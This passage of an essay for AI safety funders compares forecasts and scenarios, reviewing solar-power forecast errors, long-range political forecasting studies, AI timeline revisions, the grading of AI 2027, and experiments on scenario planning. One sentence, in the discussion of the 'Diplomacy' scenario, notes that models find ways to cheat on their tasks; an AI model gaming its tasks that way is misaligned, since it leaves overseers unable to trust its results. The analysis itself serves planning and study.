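The agency's ambitious scenarios were too low as well. The agency could fairly defend this scenario by saying that it only showed where existing policies would lead and that governments then changed those policies, but that defence doesn't cover the ambitious ones. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. In the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, which reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar installations peak at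 657 gigawatts in 2040. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that the world installed 605 gigawatts in 2025. That is 92% of the scenario's peak, fifteen years early. The three reviewers favour an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, so they have an interest in showing that the outlooks underestimated solar, but the numbers are easy to check.

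They also found that the agency had projected total energy demand fairly well. Demand changes slowly and depends on population and income, so it usually stays within a range around the recent trend. The same planners used the same methods to project the one part of the system that was growing exponentially, and those projections were poor.

Commercial forecasts, like scenarios, underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install between 124 and 157 gigawatts of solar power in 2021. By late 2021 it had raised that range to between 160 and 209 gigawatts, entirely above the earlier one, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

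The IEA's 2025 outlook has two scenarios in which solar installations average 540 and 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, as TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports. In the lower one, installations stay at about their 2024 level, but actual installations grew by 12% in 2025. The lower scenario looks similar to earlier IEA scenarios that underestimated solar growth, though one year is little evidence about a ten-year average, and growth may slow as electricity grids struggle to absorb more solar power.

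### Other surprises that scenario sets left out

Solar power might be an unusually bad case, so reviews that did not start from a well-known forecasting failure are a useful check. The Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research centre, looked back at scenarios for the United Kingdom's energy system. Only one scenario had energy use falling as far as it actually did. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold after 2002, faster than in most of the scenarios. Many scenarios also had coal power stations capturing their carbon dioxide on a large scale by 2022. Britain has no such stations and no longer uses coal for electricity.

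The range of scenarios for energy use did technically include the actual outcome. One scenario would have been enough to warn a planner who checked whether her plan failed in any of them, but not a planner who counted how many it worked in.

Forecasters didn't always underestimate change. Climate researchers relied heavily on a scenario in which the world returned to burning vast amounts of coal. Pielke argues in *Hits and Misses* that energy modellers already understood such futures to be implausible before climate researchers adopted the scenario. A scenario set can therefore cover a very wide range of futures, including a coal boom that never came, and still omit the solar boom that happened.

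The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenarios and found reasons to doubt that scenarios protect against surprise, although planners often recommend them for that purpose. In one comparison of 22 scenario studies, only about half included any sharp break with the past, and none of those that relied on a computer model did. Another review found that all 20 of the American national security studies it covered mostly extended current worries. This may be partly because planners usually pick two important uncertainties, cross them to get four scenarios, and discard developments that seem inconsistent with the resulting stories, including some that later happen.

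None of these reviews gives a general rate for how often scenario ranges contain the outcome, like the one Farmer and Lafond calculated from thousands of forecasts. Reviewers can count only the scenarios that someone published and kept, and many of those are too vague to score. The evidence does show that every scenario in a set can miss the outcome, and that adding more scenarios from the same models doesn't fix this.

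### Political forecasts over 25 years

Much of what a safety funder wants to know, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty, can't be plotted as a cost curve. Scoblic and Tetlock warned that good forecasters predicting three to five years ahead do little better than guessing, which would leave long-range planners with almost nothing. Tetlock later found a partial exception. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, deliberately choosing things that rarely change.

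The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Brazil and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1988, 13 people took part, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 took part, including 11 specialists. The score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Over 25 years, 12% of the possible changes took place. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored about 0.12, and someone who knew the 12% rate in advance and always predicted it would have scored about 0.10. The specialists scored 0.05. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

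Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting whether national borders would change. Both groups beat the base rate, but their errors grew with the forecast horizon two and a half times as fast as they had for nuclear weapons. This may be because building a bomb takes years of engineering that leaves traces, while theories about why countries break up are much weaker.

Many forecasters also failed to account for how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who started at 10% or higher gave later figures that were lower than this calculation implies. A trustee who says "10% by 2031" and "15% by 2051" may be making the same mistake, unless she has a reason to think the danger will pass.

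This was a small study, and Tetlock's team call its questions easy and the period placid. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock's team also point out how much the results depended on luck. In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years and the others gave it 18%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. They would have scored worse if there had been a war, and one run of history can't show which group had the better estimate. Likewise, as long as no AI catastrophe has happened, people who give one low odds will have the better record.

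### What carries over to AI

Some AI trends resemble cost curves closely enough for the same arithmetic to be useful. METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019, so a forecaster now has about seven yearly changes. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly noise in rapidly improving technologies was roughly three quarters of the drift. If time horizons behaved the same way, a forecast that AI will reach a given horizon in five years would typically be off by about 2.7 years. This estimate is rough, and correcting for the tendency of good years to follow good years would increase the error. It still suggests that, even when a trend is real and steady, a funder may not know whether a testing organisation that takes five years to set up will open in time.

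The calculation also assumes that a time horizon means the same thing throughout, as a dollar per watt more or less does. Farmer and Lafond had trouble even with televisions, because they got better as well as cheaper. The problem is much worse for the time horizon, which Kwa criticizes as poorly defined.

Experts underestimated progress in solar power, but they have overestimated it in other technologies. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The coal plants with carbon capture that were expected in Britain were never built. People remember the solar forecasts partly because the technology succeeded. A forecaster who moved every AI date earlier because of solar panels would be choosing a comparison that favors earlier dates.

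The comparison is weakest for takeoff speed. The random walk has a constant drift, whereas in a fast takeoff the drift would keep growing as AI did more of the research. Technological progress does sometimes speed up permanently. The cost of space launches has closely followed Wright's law, but *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a break around 2010, after which costs fell faster for each increase in the amount launched. Farmer and Lafond's data contain breaks like this, so their error ranges allow for them, but the data include no technology that took over the work of improving itself. Even a century of data from before AI could do research would provide almost no evidence about whether each doubling of AI's contribution will take 0.7 or 1.2 times as long as the one before.

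The solar scenarios are more relevant here than the cost curves because, like AI takeoff scenarios, they included a feedback loop. The modellers saw that the loop produced runaway growth without limits, thought this was absurd, and chose limits that felt realistic. Writers of takeoff scenarios must make similar choices about chips, electricity and the time experiments take. Real limits surely exist, and a forecast without them would be as poor for AI as it would have been for solar panels. But a planner can at least identify the limits that all her scenarios share, and write another scenario in which the limit with the least evidence behind it does not hold.

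## How forecasts and scenarios of AI have fared

Forecasts of AI have a much shorter record than forecasts of solar power, and for years most of it showed only how often forecasters changed their minds. Katja Grace and colleagues run large surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys gave the researchers some reason to reconsider, but a date that can move 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a fifteen-year grant.

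The 69 years between the two 2023 medians matter more to a funder than either shift. Doctoral places that a foundation pays for in 2027 would produce results around 2042, five years before the first date and 74 years before the second. The programme could therefore seem to have little time to spare or plenty, depending on which question the funder read. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, which is about as far as the first date moved in a year. A change in the answers to the same question is therefore better evidence than the date itself.

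### Eighteen months of forecasts

By late 2026, enough shorter-range forecasts had come due to be scored. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so slightly. A forecaster who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

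Some of the questions came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel that Todd joined in August 2025. On the first two questions below, he expected faster progress than most of the panel did.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
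| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current monthly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

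The last forecast was the median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024 when AI would solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 28 years before the median date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

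Todd blames his earlier misses on two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated gains at low test scores. If a score is growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

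Forecasts of AI progress differ greatly depending on whether they extend the long-run trend or the recent one. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon on METR's tasks had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 42. Farmer and Lafond's method would also have predicted too little progress here, because it keeps the gains from a fast year but then returns to the average rate.

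The table also contains less evidence than its six rows suggest, because anyone who guessed wrong about the trend would have been too low on several questions at once. Todd says that three of his panel forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and two did not. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would still do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. The questions were not independent, so the result is even weaker evidence of how good his ranges are.

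Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. A funder who moved every AI date earlier because of the table would have made these economic forecasts less accurate.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, one of the boldest by AI company leaders, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at only about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better to predict some intermediate steps too, so that outsiders could check the company's progress.

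### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than Anthropic's prediction because it gives many numbers with specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these numbers with events and calculated a pace for each, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. With more data, their preliminary estimate in July was about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

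The overall figure depends on how it is averaged. In February, averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse measure. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post by an outside reviewer, was more favorable. It found that events were only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, but noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

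Individual predictions missed in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on the test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

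The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research, was at only 17% of the predicted level. In reply, one of the forecasters pointed to revenue, which had since passed the story's forecast. The forecasters later explained that uplift scored so badly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how high it was when the story began. The measured pace is hard to interpret if the original starting estimate was wrong.

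Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to make a new forecast. The story's takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method is simple and repeatable, but it assumes that everything in the story slows by about the same amount.

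Other parts of the story had not happened at all. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, though they now doubt that they picked a good survey to measure it. The story also predicted that the leading American company would by then be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The forecasters thought Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of this because neither was secure against current AI agents. Capabilities had arrived nearly on schedule without the predicted security. For a foundation deciding whether to pay for laboratory security, this is more useful to know than the overall pace.

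Progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* was roughly to be expected. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast" case, which means that events should move more slowly than the scenario four times out of five.

### The speed-up that the model nearly ruled out

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the part of *AI 2027* that matters most for takeoff was five months ahead of schedule, based on a 1.7-fold speed-up they inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. Using their August model, they had put the chance of such an early speed-up below 4%, even with the inputs of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

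This miss came at a range of three months, where good forecasters usually do well. One unlikely event doesn't prove a model wrong, but it should change how much a funder relies on the model. Suppose that in August the funder saw a 10% chance that the model badly understated how much AI speeds up research, and a 40% chance of a speed-up this large if it did. If the model was sound, the chance of such a speed-up was 4%. After seeing the speed-up, the funder should put the chance that the model was badly wrong at 53% (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.036)).

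The event itself is also an estimate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, where progress had roughly doubled in speed. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which matches the forecasters' figure. But METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. Applying the same 80% share to that range gives 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the model's forecast might have been correct if the true figure was 1.2.

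Estimated uplift went from well behind schedule in August to ahead of it in November. Some of the change was probably real, but the rest must come from how little anyone outside the companies knew. Outsiders can look up test scores and revenue, but in August the forecasters had to estimate uplift from one study, a staff survey and one researcher's private guess. Takeoff speed depends heavily on uplift, so a funder could have followed every public trend closely and still been wrong about how near takeoff was.

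METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) suggested that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on hard, months-long projects "in under a decade". After METR's new report, all the AI Futures forecasters expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. But the report gives more evidence about when AI will automate research than about how fast AI will improve afterwards. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) separates these questions by breaking the feedback loop into three links.

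The first link is how much extra research work a company gets from a more capable model. Davidson found the evidence on this much stronger than he had expected. The second is how much that extra work speeds up research when the number of chips stays the same. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still come later. The last link is how much progress each unit of research effort yields, and the evidence on this had improved only a little. Davidson therefore shifted his view a long way toward an early date but only moderately toward an accelerating takeoff.

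In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks many people changed their minds too fast. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, then grew less comfortable with them. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that it can then quickly learn everything else, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR looked only at AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their view. Tadepalli also suspects that a good deal of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments. If so, AI accounted for less than 80% of it.

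The new forecast depends on which evidence the model has to match. The median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher came from simulated futures that matched the November speed-up. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because that implied slower growth. Both methods rely on simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability three months earlier.

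### Dates that moved both ways

A forecaster whose dates keep moving in the same direction should have moved them further to begin with, which is a reason to check the AI Futures forecasters' changes for a pattern. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI over several years. The April 2026 figures below come from the AI Futures Project's later report that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

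| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, and each revision made it earlier. He has written that in 2021 he assumed people interested in AI safety were biased toward short timelines, and that in 2022 he realised he had badly underestimated progress on two tests. Most of Kokotajlo's change came in 2020, when his median went from about 2050 to 2030. It then stayed between 2027 and 2030 until early 2026. Anyone who had planned around Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast would have had to revise their plans much less than someone who had planned around Lifland's, though the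 stability of Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't show that it is right.

Both medians moved later during 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be very fast that year and that AI might manage eight-hour tasks by August, but he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after talking to him. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the same shift across the field. Short timelines spread in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of the year people's dates were later than they had been before those models appeared. In 2026 coding agents improved, and people moved their dates earlier again.

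Lifland has tried to allow for errors in his models by choosing later dates than they give. This worked the first time, when the model behind *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028 and he said 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer. That month he again chose a later date than his model's, by a smaller margin, but by November this adjustment was in the wrong direction.

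For a funder, the size of these changes in forecasts matters more than whether they cancel out. In January 2026, someone who trusted Lifland's median of 2035 would have been comfortable founding a testing organisation that needed five years to get going. In November, when that organisation would have been less than a year old, the forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

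### Scenario sets against events

Todd's method of scoring forecasts does not work for scenarios without probabilities, but readers can still check whether events have stayed within the range the scenarios cover. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They differ in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control the most advanced systems.

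Events have already contradicted "The Plateau", a scenario in which AI companies run out of good data, investors lose interest and progress levels off during 2026. Coding agents did become routine in software teams by the middle of that year, as in the scenario, but they kept improving.

"Big AI" has done better. In this scenario, agents enter ordinary work in late 2025, and a few American companies pull ahead. Around the start of 2026, the agents make AI research 50% faster than it was with 2024 systems, which is less than the speed-up inferred for November but of the same order of magnitude. However, AI in the scenario still can't do original scientific research at that stage, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

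The technical background of "Diplomacy" also resembles the real world, where models find ways to cheat on their tasks and companies use stronger systems internally than they sell. In the scenario, a safety test in 2026 reveals hidden risks in an American model, and the alarm leads to international coordination and a pause in development. But by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on such a pause, and the closest equivalent was Anthropic's decision to delay one training run by six weeks.

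The set also includes geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves itself. The takeoff scenario covers the kind of acceleration that the AI Futures Model had nearly ruled out in August. A planner who had tested her grants against all five scenarios would have considered such acceleration more than a year in advance. But the scenarios range from a plateau to a takeoff, so almost any speed of progress would fall within them, and she would have given the plateau as much attention as the takeoff.

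The British government's five scenarios for 2030 have had less time to be proved wrong. The two in which progress slows do not describe 2026. In the fastest, "Take-Off", AI reaches about the level that the AI Futures forecasters now think could easily arrive before 2028. If they are right, "Take-Off" could come true two years or more before 2030, and none of the five scenarios would cover what AI becomes in the remaining years. Solar power similarly came close to outpacing the International Energy Agency's most ambitious scenario. A department could guard against this by considering what might happen in the two years after "Take-Off".

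The two kinds of evidence overlap, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The Centre for Future Generations says its researchers collected informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027* and Convergence Analysis's programme, and met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise each other's work. This probably improved the scenarios, but it also means that a rapid takeoff in the Centre's scenarios is not independent support for the one in *AI 2027*.

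### What the record cannot test

None of these results tests forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, because it has not arrived yet. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster may be good at precise questions about next year's test scores and bad at vague ones about human-level intelligence. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but nobody has data on how to weigh one skill against the other. An analysis of 95 past predictions about AI found that experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

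The forecasters also share most of their evidence. Mowshowitz lists a series of well-known people who changed their timelines because of METR's report within days of its release. Inside the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift than the survey data suggested, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. In August, three months before the surprise, the agreement between the project's three methods made him slightly more confident.

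Shared evidence reduces the value of asking more people. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors and each pair's errors have correlation *ρ*, the squared error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is:

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

If the errors of ten forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average error is 0.82 times that of a single forecaster, so the ten are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real correlation. But if the real one is near that, a funder would learn more from one well-informed person who uses different evidence than from ten more readers of the same report.

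Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. The industry then based its plans on it, and companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI is near could similarly attract money and talented people, which would bring AGI nearer. It could also frighten governments into slowing AI down.

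If a forecast frightens people into slowing AI down, it may never get a fair test. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters decided that their dates would assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible. Until then they hadn't made clear whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and some of them had assumed there wouldn't be one. In November they used their new dates to call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agree to one and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, critics will probably count the forecast as a failure, even though it assumed no deliberate slowdown.

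## Whether scenarios or forecasts lead to better decisions

A planning method can help people make good decisions even if it predicts poorly. For example, a foundation that tests its grants against a fast takeoff may fund laboratory security in time, even if it never thought a fast takeoff was likely. Another foundation might have an excellent forecast but ignore the unlikely outcomes in it. Researchers can't tell from past predictions which foundation would spend its money better. They can study this more directly by asking two groups to make the same decision, after giving scenarios to one group and forecasts to the other.

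When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature for their 2014 paper, they found only three experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, gave some reasons why such experiments are rare in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). He said that few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the decisions are hard to recreate in a laboratory.

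### Choosing a strategy for a fishery

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct comparison. Participants had to recommend a management strategy that would serve several goals for a fishery whose future was very uncertain. They explored the possible strategies with a computer tool, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a version that showed either scenarios without probabilities or forecasts with them.

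Parker, who worked on the experiment, said participants could put together 79 combinations of policies. Eighteen of these had a relatively high expected value, and five of the eighteen were also robust. The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways and were equally good at finding one of the eighteen. But people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. People who saw forecasts were more likely to agree that they tended to picture a single future and plan for it, even though only they were given probabilities for the alternatives.

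This is good evidence that scenarios can change what people choose. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether "robust" was the right standard. According to Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the project at its planning stage, the fishery model would contain one adaptive strategy that met the participants' conflicting goals under a wide range of assumptions. The researchers would leave it off the initial list of options and count finding it as the "correct" decision. They had good reason to value such a strategy, since they told participants that scientists disagreed about how many fish could safely be caught, but robustness was the right answer partly because they had designed the task that way.

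In this experiment, all five robust strategies were also among the eighteen with high expected value. Parker said participants found they could protect themselves against unlikely but frightening futures without giving up much.

A safety funder may have to give up more. In the foundation's original table, with all four scenarios equally likely, the testing organisation does 6.5 units of good on average and doctoral places do 6.25. The testing organisation is also the choice under minimax regret, so the funder gives up nothing by being cautious. But if a late, slow takeoff has a 40% chance and the other scenarios have 20% each, doctoral places do 7.8 units and the testing organisation 6.8. Choosing the testing organisation for its robustness would then give up 13% of the expected good. That may be sensible insurance if the odds are unreliable, but otherwise it is a waste. The fishery experiment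 can't help the funder decide, because its participants never had to give up much expected value to be robust.

A funder also can't assume that the most accurate forecast will produce the best decision. *The Forecast Trap* uses a classic model of fishery management to show that picking the model with the best forecasting score can lead to decidedly worse results for the fishery. This result comes from a simulation, not a test of how people behave, but it is a reason not to choose between planning methods on their forecasting records alone.

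### Transport experts and 30-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where invited experts assessed real investments in roads, railways, ports and other infrastructure for the next 30 years. Participants included the heads of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. Each expert read and discussed one scenario in a small group, then met the other groups and heard how the same investments had fared in their scenarios. The experts gave individual recommendations before the exercise, after one scenario and after all of them.

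In the second workshop, at an ocean port, 198 of the 285 individual judgements changed after the scenarios, either in the recommendation or in how sure the expert was of it. The experts' average confidence in their recommendations barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, because confidence rose for some investments and fell for others. In the first workshop, at a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed, again with no clear change in overall confidence.

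The changes tended to follow the scenario that each expert had used. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and 69% were against it if the group had found it wasteful. This is partly to be expected, since the same experts had just voted on how useful each investment was. But the questionnaire asked what the agency should do in reality, and the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence about which future would come. Some experts may have found good new reasons for or against an investment, but others may have found one future easier to imagine after a morning discussing it.

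A trustee who has read only *AI 2027* could be influenced in the same way. She would probably support laboratory security more than a colleague who had read only about a plateau, even if their reading had been assigned at random. The most certain people are the hardest to influence. Experts who had been completely certain changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group.

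The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings, 27 experts chose among four strategies. These ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that type and deciding later what to build.

| Strategy | Share of choices before scenarios | Share afterwards |
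|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Somewhat more flexible | 15% | 15% |
| More flexible still | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside money and decide later | 7% | 11% |

The experts still chose the least flexible strategy half of the time, perhaps because American infrastructure was in poor repair and they wanted to start building. The shift away from it was considerable for one day, but Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert to take part. Discussing transport with well-informed colleagues for a day might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The experts also discussed which investments were useful in most scenarios and which in only a few, so they may have noticed which kind of answer the organisers valued. None of them would be held accountable for the recommendations, as a foundation's trustees would.

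### Scenarios that made decisions worse

Scenarios can also distract people from better evidence. In an experiment reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets, then decided how many of each to produce. They saw demand for the past 20 weeks, which the researchers had generated by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only these figures. The other two groups also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. In one pessimistic scenario, the company was having trouble with a supplier.

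Students' forecasts were off by an average of 17 units without scenarios and 23 or 24 with them, while ordinary forecasting software was off by 11. Students with scenarios also made worse production decisions. The plan that maximized sales would have sold an average of 696 units, compared with 665 for plans made without scenarios, 628 with mild scenarios and 643 with strong ones. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence, which was severe in all three groups. The students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

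Goodwin and colleagues think that students believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand. If demand had just gone up, they took the optimistic scenario seriously and discounted the pessimistic one, although the rise was only noise. People tend to give the latest figure too much weight even without scenarios, and the scenarios gave the students a story to justify doing so.

AI forecasters may make the same mistake. A trustee who reads a plateau scenario and a takeoff scenario in the week of an impressive new model could easily dismiss the plateau, and one who reads them after a disappointing release could dismiss the takeoff. But the latest AI result is often more than noise, and Todd missed several forecasts because he gave the faster recent trend too little weight. The experiment with students is therefore a better reason to keep a scenario that conflicts with this month's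 news than to ignore the news.

The decisions in the experiments called for different things. In the fishery experiment, nobody could know which future would occur, and some strategies did well in most of the possible futures. In the phone experiment, the next week would be like the average of the previous twenty, so participants needed little more than a good estimate. A funder setting a safety budget faces uncertainty like that in the fishery experiment, but also has trends on which to base a forecast.

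Reading one scenario can also change how people judge another. In two experiments, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people's forecasts for a best or worst case moved further from the opposite case when they had seen it. The opposite case should have made no difference, because demand in a boom is the same whether or not someone has also read about a slump. This effect could distort a table like the foundation's. A trustee who has just scored laboratory security in a fast takeoff might score it too low in a slow one because the two futures seem different. Having different people score each scenario could avoid this.

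### Confidence is not the same as a narrow range

Supporters often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, but two of the early student experiments seem to contradict each other. Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for a forecast, with a range around it, on strategic issues they had chosen themselves, such as a company's market share. Their ranges became wider after they had worked with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none before forecasting a variable over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made the students more confident in their forecasts, and their confidence was no lower after two conflicting scenarios than after one.

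The explanation may be partly that Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because he asked them twice, and partly that the MBA students knew more about their subjects. But the results also concern different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished between how sure people felt about a forecast and how wide a range of values they thought possible, and found that scenarios affected the two differently. Someone can read two stories about AI, widen her range for its arrival from ten years to twenty, and still feel surer of her forecast because she now understands what might happen. A foundation that wants to know whether scenarios have made its trustees more open to surprise should therefore ask for their ranges rather than their confidence.

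The wording of the request can also affect how extreme people's answers are. Scenario planners often ask for "plausible" extremes instead of probable ones, hoping that people will think more broadly. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this during the coronavirus pandemic in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025). They showed participants diagrams of the forces affecting either the pandemic or the housing market in Britain, and asked for a high and a low value for the outcomes. They asked some participants for "probable" extremes, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. Only "surprising" led to more extreme answers. The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis showed that people interpreted the two words similarly.

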